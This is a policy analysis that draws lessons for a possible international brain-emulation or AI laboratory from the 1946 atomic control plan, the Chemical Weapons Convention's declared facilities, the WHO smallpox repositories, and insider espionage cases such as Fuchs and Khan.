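*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the Authority's charter spread mines, plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a "strategic balance". The consultants thought a single site would be dangerous. In 1946 all the large American atomic plants were in the United States, and other nations had no protection against them except trust in American intentions or a secret programme of their own. The dangerous plants would be allocated to countries on security grounds, and each host could then choose a location that suited its economy.

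The consultants acknowledged that the Authority could not defend its plants if a host government sent in its army, and that a UN guard would be "little more than a token". Other nations would be protected by having similar plants on their own territory, so a seizure would not put them at a disadvantage, and it would give them an unmistakable warning. The consultants thought the host would need a year or more to produce enough bombs to affect a war, provided the Authority had kept stockpiles small and the designs as safe as possible.

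One of the drafters, whom Wu quotes, imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" breaking the treaty. His soldiers push the Authority's staff out of a plant, and his scientists need about a year to make a bomb. Meanwhile the other members, having heard nothing from their inspectors, go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant first. Bernard Baruch, the financier who took the plan to the United Nations, thought the warning might be as short as three months and that new technology could shorten it further.

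By this reasoning, a single emulation laboratory has the worst possible layout, because its host would hold the only scanners, the only large emulation computer and most of the specialists. The warning would also be far shorter than a year. A government that seized 20,000 H100s could complete a training run above the agreed limit before other governments had established what had happened. Building a useful AI system would take longer, but how much longer would depend on what the seizing government already knew, not on a slow industrial process.

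Spreading the sites would help less than it did in the atomic plan, however. The consultants assumed that if one country seized its plants, the others could do the same, and that fear of this would deter everyone. A pause on AI, by contrast, is meant to address the risk that a sufficiently capable system might be disastrous whoever built it. If the treaty broke down and five host states each took over a large computer, they would be in the kind of race the pause was meant to prevent. Instead of relying on a balance between countries, as the 1946 plan did, members might do better with computers that they could disable remotely, or with the division of labour mentioned earlier, in which no country hosts every stage.

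### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

Baruch presented the American proposal to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to escape punishment. The consultants had deliberately left enforcement out. When Baruch consulted them and Acheson's committee, they unanimously opposed including sanctions, apparently because they thought sanctions were unworkable in the political conditions. In their view, the plan could only provide a warning, and governments would have to decide how to respond.

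The Soviet Union had made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations, where it was usually outvoted. It also objected to the plan's sequence, in which control of raw materials came first. That meant admitting foreign surveyors to Soviet territory while the United States kept its bombs and plants until later. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had presented this sequence to American readers as an advantage, because the United States would be "in a favorable position" if the plan collapsed during the transition. Zaidi and Dafoe call the arrangement in Baruch's version a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could withdraw after learning where the Soviet mines were and before giving up much itself.

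Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that disarmament come before international control. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each would enforce the ban on itself through its own laws. On 30 December the commission adopted the main lines of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Gromyko later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

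Stalin would probably have rejected the plan however it was worded. Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. In their account, by mid-1946 the American administration had also lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda.

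The collapse therefore provides very little evidence about whether the Authority could have detected cheating, because it never had any inspectors. It is better evidence about what a government must give up before such a body can start. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreigners, and the United States would have had to begin giving up its lead, before the plan brought any verification benefits. An emulation laboratory would be easier to start in one respect, since no country has a human emulation to surrender. But it would also need chips and AI specialists, and a state that is ahead in AI might hesitate to send either to a building it did not control.

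Goldschmidt, who had taken part in the affair, drew a different lesson. He came to see the Western majority's rejection of a Soviet offer as "the better being the enemy of the good". In June 1947 the Soviet Union went further than before and offered periodic international inspection of national mines and plants, though still only after the United States had disarmed. The Western majority, already committed to international ownership, never treated the offer as a basis for discussion and voted it down nine to two in April 1948. Goldschmidt doubted that a treaty could have been ready before the first Soviet test and suspected that Moscow may have counted on a refusal. But the offer included inspection of uranium mines, which the 1968 treaty did not secure. Governments that held out for a single emulation laboratory would similarly risk rejecting a system of inspected national laboratories that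 they could have had.

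## One declared facility per state under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments later agreed to concentrate one kind of dangerous research, but country by country. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and now with 193 member states, bans chemical weapons but lets members make limited amounts of the most dangerous agents for medicine, research and defence against chemical attack. A state that makes more than small quantities must do so at one declared laboratory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects these laboratories, so this arrangement has a record to examine, unlike the atomic plan of 1946.

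### Four sizes of laboratory

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers agents with few peaceful uses, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. Under Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, each state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals at any time and acquire no more than one tonne a year. For comparison, the eight countries that declared chemical weapons had about 70,500 tonnes in the most dangerous category.

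The main laboratory is the "single small-scale facility". Its equipment must work in batches. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. Inspectors check these limits on their first visit. They also have to check quantities, because 500 litres of liquid weighs roughly half a tonne and a few full batches could exceed the annual ceiling.

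Part VI then makes exceptions for smaller amounts.

| Laboratory | Limit | What the state declares | What inspectors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility, one per state | The national ceiling of one tonne, plus the limits on vessels | Location, equipment, past production and next year's plans | Whether the quantities are correct and below one tonne |
| One further facility for protective work | 10 kg a year | Much the same | Whether the quantities match the stated need, and whether anyone has made undeclared agents or diverted declared ones |
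| Approved research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities, with no limit on their number | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Much the same | The same as for the further protective facility |
| Other research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratories | Less than 100 g a year each | Nothing | Nothing |

All the declared laboratories are open to inspection and to monitoring by on-site instruments. According to the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW has to give only 24 hours' notice before its inspectors arrive in the country, and their visit has no time limit. An ordinary chemical plant gets five days' notice, and the visit can last at most 24 hours.

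### Why each state has its own

The treaty's rules suggest some reasons for allowing one facility per state instead of one for the world, though the text does not give the drafters' reasons. An army that may face nerve agents needs real samples to test its masks, detectors and antidotes. If the only laboratory were international, rival governments might learn which of those defences failed. A world laboratory would also have to ship nerve agents to its users or bring the users to the laboratory. The Convention discourages such shipments by requiring both governments to notify the OPCW 30 days ahead and forbidding the recipient to pass the chemicals on to a third state.

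Most countries do not want a laboratory of this kind. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states with declared Schedule 1 facilities for 2026, among them the United States, China, India, Pakistan and Iran. The rule therefore produced a fairly short list of sites without denying any member the right to have a facility.

The exemption for small laboratories probably reflects how useful some of these poisons are. The list in *Chemical Weapon Convention Act 2000*, from India's national authority (NACWC), includes nitrogen mustards, one of which became an early cancer drug, and saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. Members later relaxed the 30-day notification rule for medical shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, so even notification could interfere with ordinary work. The exemption excludes protective work, which suggests the drafters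 worried more about military laboratories than hospitals.

National law can cover work that the OPCW does not. In Britain, anyone who wants to make, keep or use a Schedule 1 chemical generally needs a government licence, whatever the amount. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) lists 11 organisations licensed for medical, pharmaceutical or research use, two of which were also allowed to produce the chemicals. Britain's one declared Schedule 1 facility is the defence laboratory at Porton Down, so both producers presumably stay below 100 grams. The department makes a few exemptions, partly to avoid "over-burdensome and unnecessary licensing" and to support medical research.

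### What inspectors found at declared sites

Concentrating Schedule 1 work in a few facilities has clearly made close inspection practical. At the end of 2024, OPCW (2025) counted 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in 24 states. Inspectors visited 11 of them that year and spent about 21 inspector-days on each. At that rate, they would reach every facility about once every two and a half years. They also visited 137 of the 4,441 general chemical plants open to inspection, and at that rate a full round would take 32 years. If the OPCW inspected all the industrial sites open to inspection as often as the Schedule 1 facilities, it would have to carry out nearly 2,000 inspections a year instead of 200.

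Sender and recipient reports also match much more often for Schedule 1 chemicals. Members declared 29 international transfers of these chemicals for 2023, and both sender and recipient reported 28 of them. Of 807 larger transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members, 567 showed discrepancies. Having one declared facility per state may explain only part of this difference, since Schedule 1 shipments are few and both sides must announce them beforehand.

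Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" at any industrial site in 2024, including the Schedule 1 facilities. Eleven of the 200 inspections left issues for follow-up, and 108 led to requests for more information in declarations. These results are encouraging, but a government planning to cheat would have little reason to do so at the facility inspectors visit most often.

The OPCW's success is better documented for weapons that governments admitted to having. It verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, finishing with the American one in July 2023, and the destruction or conversion of all 97 declared production facilities. The UN's disarmament research institute counts 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons by August 2025 (UNIDIR, 2026).

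### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, shortly after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. In 2014 it shipped out its declared chemicals, and other countries destroyed them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it had declared.

The list was incomplete, and inspectors soon had reason to think so. From 2014 they raised 26 problems with Syria's declaration. The government amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and six chemical agents, but 19 of the problems were still open at the end of 2024. Inspectors also had the right to visit the Barzah research centre twice a year, with access to every room. In November 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical there, and six years later they still lacked the information to close the case. Inspecting declared sites and documents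 showed that something was wrong but did not lead inspectors to the missing weapons.

A change of government led to the discovery of more undeclared chemical weapons in Syria. After President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, the new authorities handed over boxes of documents and let inspectors interview former weapons experts. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counts more than 100 suspected locations on top of the 26 that Syria had declared. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these places. According to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of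 the bombs in August. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such effort since 2014. Some material may never be recovered, since 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had reported them.

The Convention addresses hidden sites by letting any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state, declared or not, at 12 hours' notice. No member had requested one when the UK National Authority wrote its guide, and the OPCW received no requests in 2024. One likely reason is that the accuser has to name a place and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing there. The draft pause agreement's visits to suspected sites could also go unused, even if neither the United States nor China blocked them.

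Looking for hidden weapons also depends on funding that governments can withdraw. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reported in October that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, months after the discoveries in Syria.

### The Novichok poisonings

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists developed. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. Less than six months earlier, the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's entire declared stockpile. In 2020 laboratories found a related agent in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

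The OPCW could identify the poison afterwards, but it has not established which laboratory made it. Russia is not among the 24 states with declared Schedule 1 facilities for 2026, so inspectors have no such site there to visit routinely. Having no declared facility is not in itself a violation, because a state that makes no Schedule 1 chemicals, or makes less than 100 grams for medical research, has nothing to declare.

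The poisonings also exposed two weaknesses in the thresholds. A few milligrams of a nerve agent can kill, so an amount far too small for a battlefield is more than enough for an assassin. Novichoks were also not on Schedule 1 in 2018, so the rules on declared facilities did not cover them, although using them as weapons was already illegal. In 2019, members changed the Convention's lists for the first time, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, Novichoks among them (OPCW, *Declarations Handbook*, 2022). The existing declaration rules then applied to the new entries (OPCW, 2020).

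In Syria, the failure was in finding clandestine sites. The Novichok cases look like the same failure, although nobody can rule out diversion from a legitimate laboratory without knowing which laboratory made the agent. Replacing the 28 declared laboratories with a single international one would have made routine inspection even cheaper, but it would not have led anyone to the Syrian bombs. The Convention's closed list makes it illegal to produce more than 100 grams a year at an undeclared site, whatever the purpose, but even that did not help until somebody knew where to look.

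### A similar licence for emulation

A treaty on emulation could copy the Convention's tiers. Each state would have one national facility for human emulation and several approved laboratories for smaller brains, while work on the smallest brains would be exempt. The equivalent of the Convention's extra protective facility might be a second site, where a separate team would test whether emulations were accurate and safe.

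The limits could keep the Convention's proportions, in which ten kilograms is a hundredth of the one-tonne ceiling and 100 grams is a ten-thousandth. The scheme below applies those fractions to a human brain of 86 billion neurons and a computer of 20,000 chips.

| Tier | Largest brain model | Computing limit | Typical work | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national facility | 86 billion neurons | 20,000 H100-equivalents | Human emulation | Resident inspectors and continuous monitoring of the chips |
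| Approved laboratories | 860 million neurons | 200 H100-equivalents | Mice, with about 70 million neurons | Yearly declarations, visits and monitoring of the chips |
| Exempt laboratories | 8.6 million neurons | 2 H100-equivalents | Worms, flies and larval zebrafish | National licences at most |

The sizes are sensible, but a two-chip limit would cover a great many university laboratories that have nothing to do with emulation. The draft pause agreement's limit of 16 would be more practical. Computing also needs much closer supervision than chemistry. A visit every two or three years may be enough for a laboratory with small vessels, but not for a computer that could pass the agreed training limit in less than a day. The limits on the vessels themselves are a better model. A rule that the national facility run its emulations on processors poorly suited to AI training would similarly restrict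 what the equipment could do between visits.

Scanning could have a quantity threshold too. A threshold of one ten-thousandth of a human brain would be about 120 cubic millimetres, far more than researchers have imaged in detail so far. Brain banks could account for donated tissue much as chemists account for sarin. But several laboratories could each stay under the threshold by scanning a different part of a brain, then combine the results. The Convention limits the equivalent loophole for chemicals by capping each country's total. An emulation treaty would need a cap as well, preferably one that covers groups of countries that share data.

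Thresholds make much less sense for the search for the brain's learning rules. An inspector can detect a missing kilogram of a chemical by comparing the amount a laboratory made with the amounts it used, stored and shipped, but this accounting can't detect that someone has copied a learning rule. The danger also doesn't necessarily grow with the size of the experiment. If the critics of emulation are right about learning rules, this scheme would exempt some of the most dangerous work because the animals are small.

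Even thresholds that work at first would go out of date. A tonne of sarin will be as deadly in 2050 as it is today, but better software could let 200 chips do what now takes 20,000. A treaty meant to last for decades would therefore have to lower its computing limits repeatedly. The Convention's members took 22 years to make their first change to its list of chemicals, and did so only after the attack in Salisbury.

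## Two laboratories for the world's smallpox virus

Governments came much closer to a single world laboratory with smallpox than with nerve agents. Since the end of 1983, only two laboratories have had permission to keep the live virus. One is in Atlanta, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. The other is in Russia, first in Moscow and since 1994 at the Vector institute in Koltsovo, Siberia. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, inspects both.

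Hardly anyone wanted the virus, which helped. Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it, and laboratories lost very little by giving up their vials after the last natural case, in Somalia in October 1977.

### From 75 laboratories to two

When WHO began its survey in 1975, nobody knew how many laboratories had the virus. Its staff wrote to governments and to the directors of 823 virus laboratories, then searched medical journals for papers on smallpox and wrote to the laboratories that had published them. Fenner and colleagues (1988) put the number of laboratories with the virus at 75 in *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of WHO's history of the eradication campaign. Laboratories often kept a sample simply to compare with specimens from suspected cases.

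The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, then passed a resolution each year from 1976 to 1978, each stricter than the last. The resolutions were requests, not backed by a treaty, but accidents made them more persuasive. In 1973 a laboratory worker in London caught smallpox, which spread to two hospital visitors, who died. In August 1978 a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham caught it and died. The professor in charge of the laboratory killed himself a few days before she died. Within about a year, five of the eight European laboratories that still had the virus had given it up.

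| Date | Laboratories with the virus | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 75 | WHO had started its survey |
| July 1977 | 18 | The Assembly had asked laboratories to destroy stocks they did not need |
| End of 1978 | 13 | The Assembly had asked all laboratories except WHO's designated centres to give up the virus |
| End of 1979 | 7 | An expert commission had recommended a maximum of four sites, with regular inspections |
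| End of 1980 | 6 | The Assembly had accepted the commission's advice |
| End of 1981 | 4 | The last Asian holder had given up its stock |
| End of 1982 | 3 | Only Atlanta, Moscow and a South African laboratory remained |
| End of 1983 | 2 | South Africa had given up its stock |

The yearly figures come from Fenner and colleagues. *Smallpox stocks do not belong to the United States or Russia* (Hammond, 2011) lists only ten holders in November 1978, so even the official records differ slightly.

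WHO mostly took the answers on trust. Several directors who had honestly reported having no virus later found some in their freezers, so the true total in 1975 was above 75. In 1979 forgotten stocks turned up in California and Tanzania. WHO wanted to reduce the number of places where an accident could happen, and it succeeded. The Birmingham outbreak was the last one on record. But WHO had not designed the survey to catch a government that lied.

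### What inspectors may see

A 2007 Assembly resolution requires WHO to inspect each site every two years and publish its findings, without sensitive details, but the intervals have sometimes been longer. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no inspections at Koltsovo between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that included the covid-19 pandemic. Inspectors returned to Koltsovo in November 2025 and to Atlanta in late April 2026. They found nothing in Atlanta that needed immediate correction, according to WHO (2026), but asked CDC for a plan to deal with smaller points.

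WHO (2018), the report on an earlier Atlanta visit, describes inspectors' work in more detail. The team spent five days there in May 2017, including one on the high-containment laboratory and its support systems. CDC let two inspectors into the long-term virus store. The team examined the inventory system and logbooks, and chose footage of a past transfer of material to watch. They saw nobody at work, because WHO times its visits for the annual shutdown, when inspectors can enter rooms that are hard to reach while live virus is in use. They asked for a document on fumigation in the isolation hospital but did not receive it.

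The inspections mainly check safety. The 2017 team looked at air filters, glove seals and whether trainers had signed the training records. Comparing a logbook with a freezer may show that a vial is missing, but a scientist could take a little virus from a vial and grow more without leaving a gap on the shelf. An emulation laboratory would need far closer supervision, because a forbidden training run there could finish in less than a day.

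The two hosts do take part in inspections of each other's laboratories. Two people from the Russian repository joined the 2017 inspection as observers, although they had to leave for the inspectors' private discussions, and CDC staff have taken part in inspections at Koltsovo. David Evans, a Canadian virologist who has inspected Atlanta twice, thinks this contact lowers suspicion. "It keeps people talking to each other," he says in Talk With Rattan's *Trump’s W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025), a repost of a New York Times report. Two emulation laboratories, one in the United States and one in China, would keep this advantage, but a single laboratory would have no second host to exchange visits with.

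WHO also reviews research before it starts. A committee with members from every WHO region oversees all work with the live virus, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. It votes on that work every year, according to *Report on work with live variola virus*, a presentation by Hutson, the head of CDC's poxvirus branch. The committee is officially advisory, but the Times report says WHO can refuse permission. In November 2024, members backed further work on drugs and vaccines and advised developers of rapid tests to use as little live virus as possible (WHO, *Progress reports*, 2025). Emulation would benefit from a similar review, since an inspector who knows an experiment's purpose is more likely to notice when the work departs from it.

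### Virus outside the two laboratories

While WHO was collecting the world's stocks, the Soviet Union was developing smallpox as a weapon. It had joined the United States in 1966 in proposing a stronger eradication campaign, had signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, and hosted one of the two repositories. Fenner and colleagues published a photograph of the Moscow laboratory's entrance, with a list of authorised people on the door and a caption explaining that the director kept the key. These controls did not restrict the weapons programme, which had its own virus at other sites. Western governments learned how large the programme was from defectors, including Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, in 1992.

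Fenner and colleagues had recognised that a state might secretly keep the virus. They suggested resumed vaccination as a warning sign, since a country that did this would now look as if it might be planning an attack. This sign resembles the "red light" in the 1946 atomic plan, but it was the defectors who exposed the Soviet programme.

In 1994 Russia moved its official stock from Moscow to Vector, an institute that had worked on smallpox for the weapons programme. The move may have improved physical security, but Russia, as the host state, had in effect picked the new custodian, and WHO accepted the choice. According to an American intelligence assessment cited in the Times report, Russia probably still hides some virus for military use.

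Other virus stayed off the list because people forgot about it. In July 2014, officials moved six vials of smallpox under police escort to Atlanta from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency near Washington. Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH* reported that two of them contained live virus. The vials had survived for decades in a country that hosts a repository and helped lead the eradication campaign. Fenner and colleagues had expected finds like this, because laboratories rarely empty their freezers completely and the people who know what is in them eventually leave.

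So a closed list can't show that nothing exists elsewhere. But it simplified the response to the 2014 discovery, since nobody had to ask what the vials were for or whether the agency could keep them. Tom Frieden, then CDC's director, said the vials should have been destroyed decades earlier.

Concentrating the virus at two authorised sites also did not prevent accidents there. In September 2019 a gas explosion during repairs at Vector started a fire and injured a worker. Russian officials said that part of the building held no dangerous material. WHO had inspected the institute seven months before, and its next listed inspection was four years later. Nobody outside appears to have caught anything, but a similar fire at a single emulation laboratory could halt the field.

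### Custodians nobody can dismiss

WHO intended to destroy both stocks eventually. In 1986 its expert committee recommended destroying them in October 1987, subject to approval by another committee. In 1996 the Assembly set a new date of June 1999, then postponed destruction when the date came. In 2011, when Dawn reported a "stormy discussion" in Geneva, the United States and Russia still wanted to keep the virus and other countries still wanted it destroyed. In 2024 the Assembly again endorsed keeping it, and it plans another review by 2029.

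Hammond, who wrote his brief for a campaign to destroy the stocks, argues that they do not belong to the hosts. Laboratories in many countries gave their virus to centres that WHO had designated, and the Assembly could withdraw its authorisation or choose another site. This is a persuasive reading of the resolutions, but even Hammond says that moving the stocks is not practical, and the Assembly has no means of entering either building to remove them. The hosts are also less isolated than they were. The 2024 decision followed consensus advice from WHO's own committee, so it was not simply two governments defying the rest.

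A host can also leave the organisation that inspects it. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) records that the United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026. In March, in a letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), twenty senators asked whether the government still accepted WHO's authority over the Atlanta stock and how it would check on Russia's. Inspectors arrived in Atlanta about six weeks later. The arrangement therefore continued for at least one inspection after the withdrawal, but this depended on the American government choosing to let the inspectors in.

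The host of an emulation laboratory would have a stronger reason to refuse to close it. Smallpox virus has little economic value, whereas a working emulation, or the computer that runs it, might be worth a great deal. To be able to shut the laboratory down, members would need something more than a vote, such as control over a part of the system that the host could not replace.

### What the rules did to research

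Concentrating the virus in two centres slowed work with live virus at first. After 1977 both centres spent more than three years building and testing new high-containment laboratories. Fenner and colleagues report that both stopped research with live virus during that time, though the Atlanta centre continued to study the virus's DNA. The other laboratories that still had the virus were giving up their work with it in the same years.

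Later progress was steady but not fast. According to WHO slides on the research programme for 2020 to 2023, Vector still had 88 virus samples it had not fully sequenced, nearly four decades after the two sites became the only ones holding the virus. WHO also noted that every live-virus project the committee's scientific subcommittee approved for 2013 and 2014 extended an earlier one. The rules may have discouraged new ideas, or few people may just have had a reason to propose any once the disease was gone.

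The programme produced useful medicines. American regulators approved the antiviral drug tecovirimat for smallpox in 2018, and Russia approved another, NIOCH-14, in 2022. Doctors have also used drugs from the programme against mpox, a related disease. Nobody can say what more laboratories would have achieved, but the loss was probably modest. Scientists elsewhere could still study related viruses, and that research provides much of the evidence for new smallpox treatments. Emulation researchers could likewise study flies and mice, although in their field the animal research may be the dangerous part.

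The main argument for keeping the live virus is that developers need it to test more drugs. WHO's committee takes this view, and a researcher whom Grant quoted in The Scientist had grown less confident that existing countermeasures would work. Two virologists argued in the same magazine for keeping the virus, Joklik in *The Remaining Smallpox Virus Stocks Are Too Valuable To Be Destroyed* and Sandakhchiev in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*. D.A. Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign, and the People's Health Movement (PHM), a network of health activists, opposed keeping it. Fenner and colleagues thought scientific need was the only good reason to keep the virus, and by 1986 WHO's experts believed that copies of its DNA in non-infectious fragments had largely removed that need.

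Sandakhchiev may have been right, but he had a stake in the question because he ran Vector. Only people at the two sites have recent experience with live smallpox virus, so some of the best-informed advice on whether to keep it comes from people whose work depends on it. The staff of a single emulation laboratory would be in the same position if members ever asked whether it should close.

### Could anyone recall emulation data?

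Destroying every vial would no longer remove the virus for good, because scientists can build viruses from DNA sequences, and the smallpox sequence has been public since the 1990s. Evans, the inspector who praised the exchange of visits, led a team that reported in 2018 that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered from a company. Gavi's *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?* (2026) points out that re-creating smallpox would still take deliberate laboratory work. WHO has rules on who may make, hold and share the virus's DNA, and its secretariat wants governments to write them into national law. Compliance with these rules is much harder to check than the stocks held by two laboratories.

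For its first decade, the consolidation dealt with objects that officials could count and inspectors could watch being destroyed. Emulation data would be information from the start, and nobody can prove that a deleted file had no copies.

The size of a human wiring map would give some protection against theft. The smallpox genome is about 186,000 letters long and fits in an email. A wiring map of a few petabytes would be more than ten billion times larger, and a thief would need at least 10,000 chips to run it at full speed. But a rule for how neurons learn might take up only a few pages, and if it leaked, it would be as hard to take back as the smallpox sequence.

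Human brain emulation has one advantage over smallpox because nobody has yet mapped a whole human brain. WHO had to search for stocks that laboratories had accumulated over decades. A closed list that took effect before the first scan of a whole human brain could specify where every copy of a map may be kept and who may read it, but it would come too late for the maps of the fly brain and of small pieces of human brain that researchers have already published.

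## Insiders and host governments at Los Alamos, Urenco and Eurodif

Even with rules about who may keep a copy, a member of staff could make another one, or the host state could lock its partners out. Both have happened in shared nuclear projects. Spies at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union the design of the atomic bomb, and a year after the war the United States cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. In the 1970s an engineer took secret designs from Urenco, a European project, to Pakistan. France later refused to deliver uranium from Eurodif to Iran, which had helped pay for the plant.

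### The spies at Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, divided the work among distant sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb. He also divided the staff into compartments so that each person would know only what the job required. Most workers at Oak Ridge found out what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima.

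People talked more freely inside Los Alamos than anywhere else in the Manhattan Project, even though the project's secrets came together there. Oppenheimer thought his scientists could not design a bomb without discussing one another's problems, and Groves reluctantly let them attend weekly talks on the whole laboratory's progress.

At least four people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came with the British team in 1944 and worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old American physicist, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* credits him with sending important secrets before Fuchs did. David Greenglass, an army machinist, sketched parts that his workshop made. Historians identified the fourth, an army technician called Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

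Fuchs had remarkable access for one person. Before Los Alamos he had worked in New York on one of the enrichment methods for Oak Ridge, so he had seen both sides of the project's main division. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He was still at Los Alamos in 1946 for a conference on the hydrogen bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Several recruits in one laboratory can also confirm each other's information without ever meeting. Moscow could compare Fuchs's reports with Hall's, which was useful because Soviet intelligence chiefs suspected a trick.

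Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union are rough. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists cited a figure of about two years for all the scientists who spied, taken together. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, judged that without spying the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, instead of 1949. Espionage saved no more than that because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. A stolen rule for how neurons learn might save its recipient much more time, since a small group with a few chips could start using it at once.

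Nobody at Los Alamos caught the spies. In 1949 American codebreakers deciphered a wartime Soviet message that named Fuchs, according to Max Perutz's *Klaus Fuchs* in the London Review of Books. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test. Hall denied everything when the FBI questioned him in 1951. Gusterson (2023) explains that prosecutors could not use the deciphered cables in court without revealing that the United States could read them, so Hall never stood trial.

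Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the project's Chicago laboratory, escaped arrest for a similar reason. The historian Harvey Klehr says in an article by Pruitt for the History channel that charging Hiskey would have exposed the secret project. An emulation laboratory with secrets to protect would also be tempted to remove a suspect quietly, and its members might never learn what information they had lost.

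MI5, the British security service, cleared Fuchs despite old reports that he was a communist, and the Americans relied on that clearance. A multinational laboratory would probably have to rely on its members' vetting in the same way, because few governments would let foreign agents investigate their citizens.

### The law that shut Britain out

Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed in Quebec in 1943 to pool their countries' work on the bomb, and in 1944 to keep doing so after the war. In November 1945, Wu notes, the United States, Britain and Canada publicly declared that they would seek international control of atomic energy. On 1 August 1946, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. It made sharing atomic secrets with any other country a crime, with no exception for Britain, and the worst offences carried the death penalty.

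Espionage helped bring this about. While Congress was working on the bill, news broke that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the joint project in Canada, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Most members of Congress also didn't know about the agreements between Roosevelt and Churchill. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no such law if the Senate had seen the Quebec Agreement.

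The United States could exclude Britain without using soldiers because the plants, the uranium and most of the staff were already on American soil. During the war, American officials had also kept British scientists out of Hanford, so Britain knew less about making plutonium than about designing a bomb.

But about two dozen members of Britain's team had worked at Los Alamos, and others had designed reactors in Canada under John Cockcroft, who came home to run the new British atomic research centre. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, and Congress allowed close cooperation again in 1958.

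The second site, in Canada, had therefore reduced the damage. But Britain also used the same experience to become the world's third nuclear power. If every member of an emulation laboratory had enough trained people to continue without the host, each could also staff a clandestine site.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo, which established Urenco, a joint enterprise that enriches uranium for power stations. Its centrifuges can also produce material for bombs, so a Joint Committee of the three governments oversees security and any transfer of the technology. Voûte (2020), in *Perceptions of Responsibility*, describes preventing the technology's spread as a shared responsibility of the three states. In practice, each relied on the others' officials to enforce the rules in their own countries.

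In 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, attributes his access to secret documents to confusion over clearances. He had permission to see only low-level documents about the project, but FDO gave him secret ones. The Joint Committee was supposed to approve any employee from outside Urenco's three member countries, but a security officer failed to tell it about Khan and later had to retire.

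Khan spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge. He took papers home, where his wife helped translate them, and colleagues saw him with a notepad in the production area at Almelo. Because Urenco had pooled its members' work, Khan could copy German designs as well as Dutch ones, even though he worked for a Dutch subcontractor.

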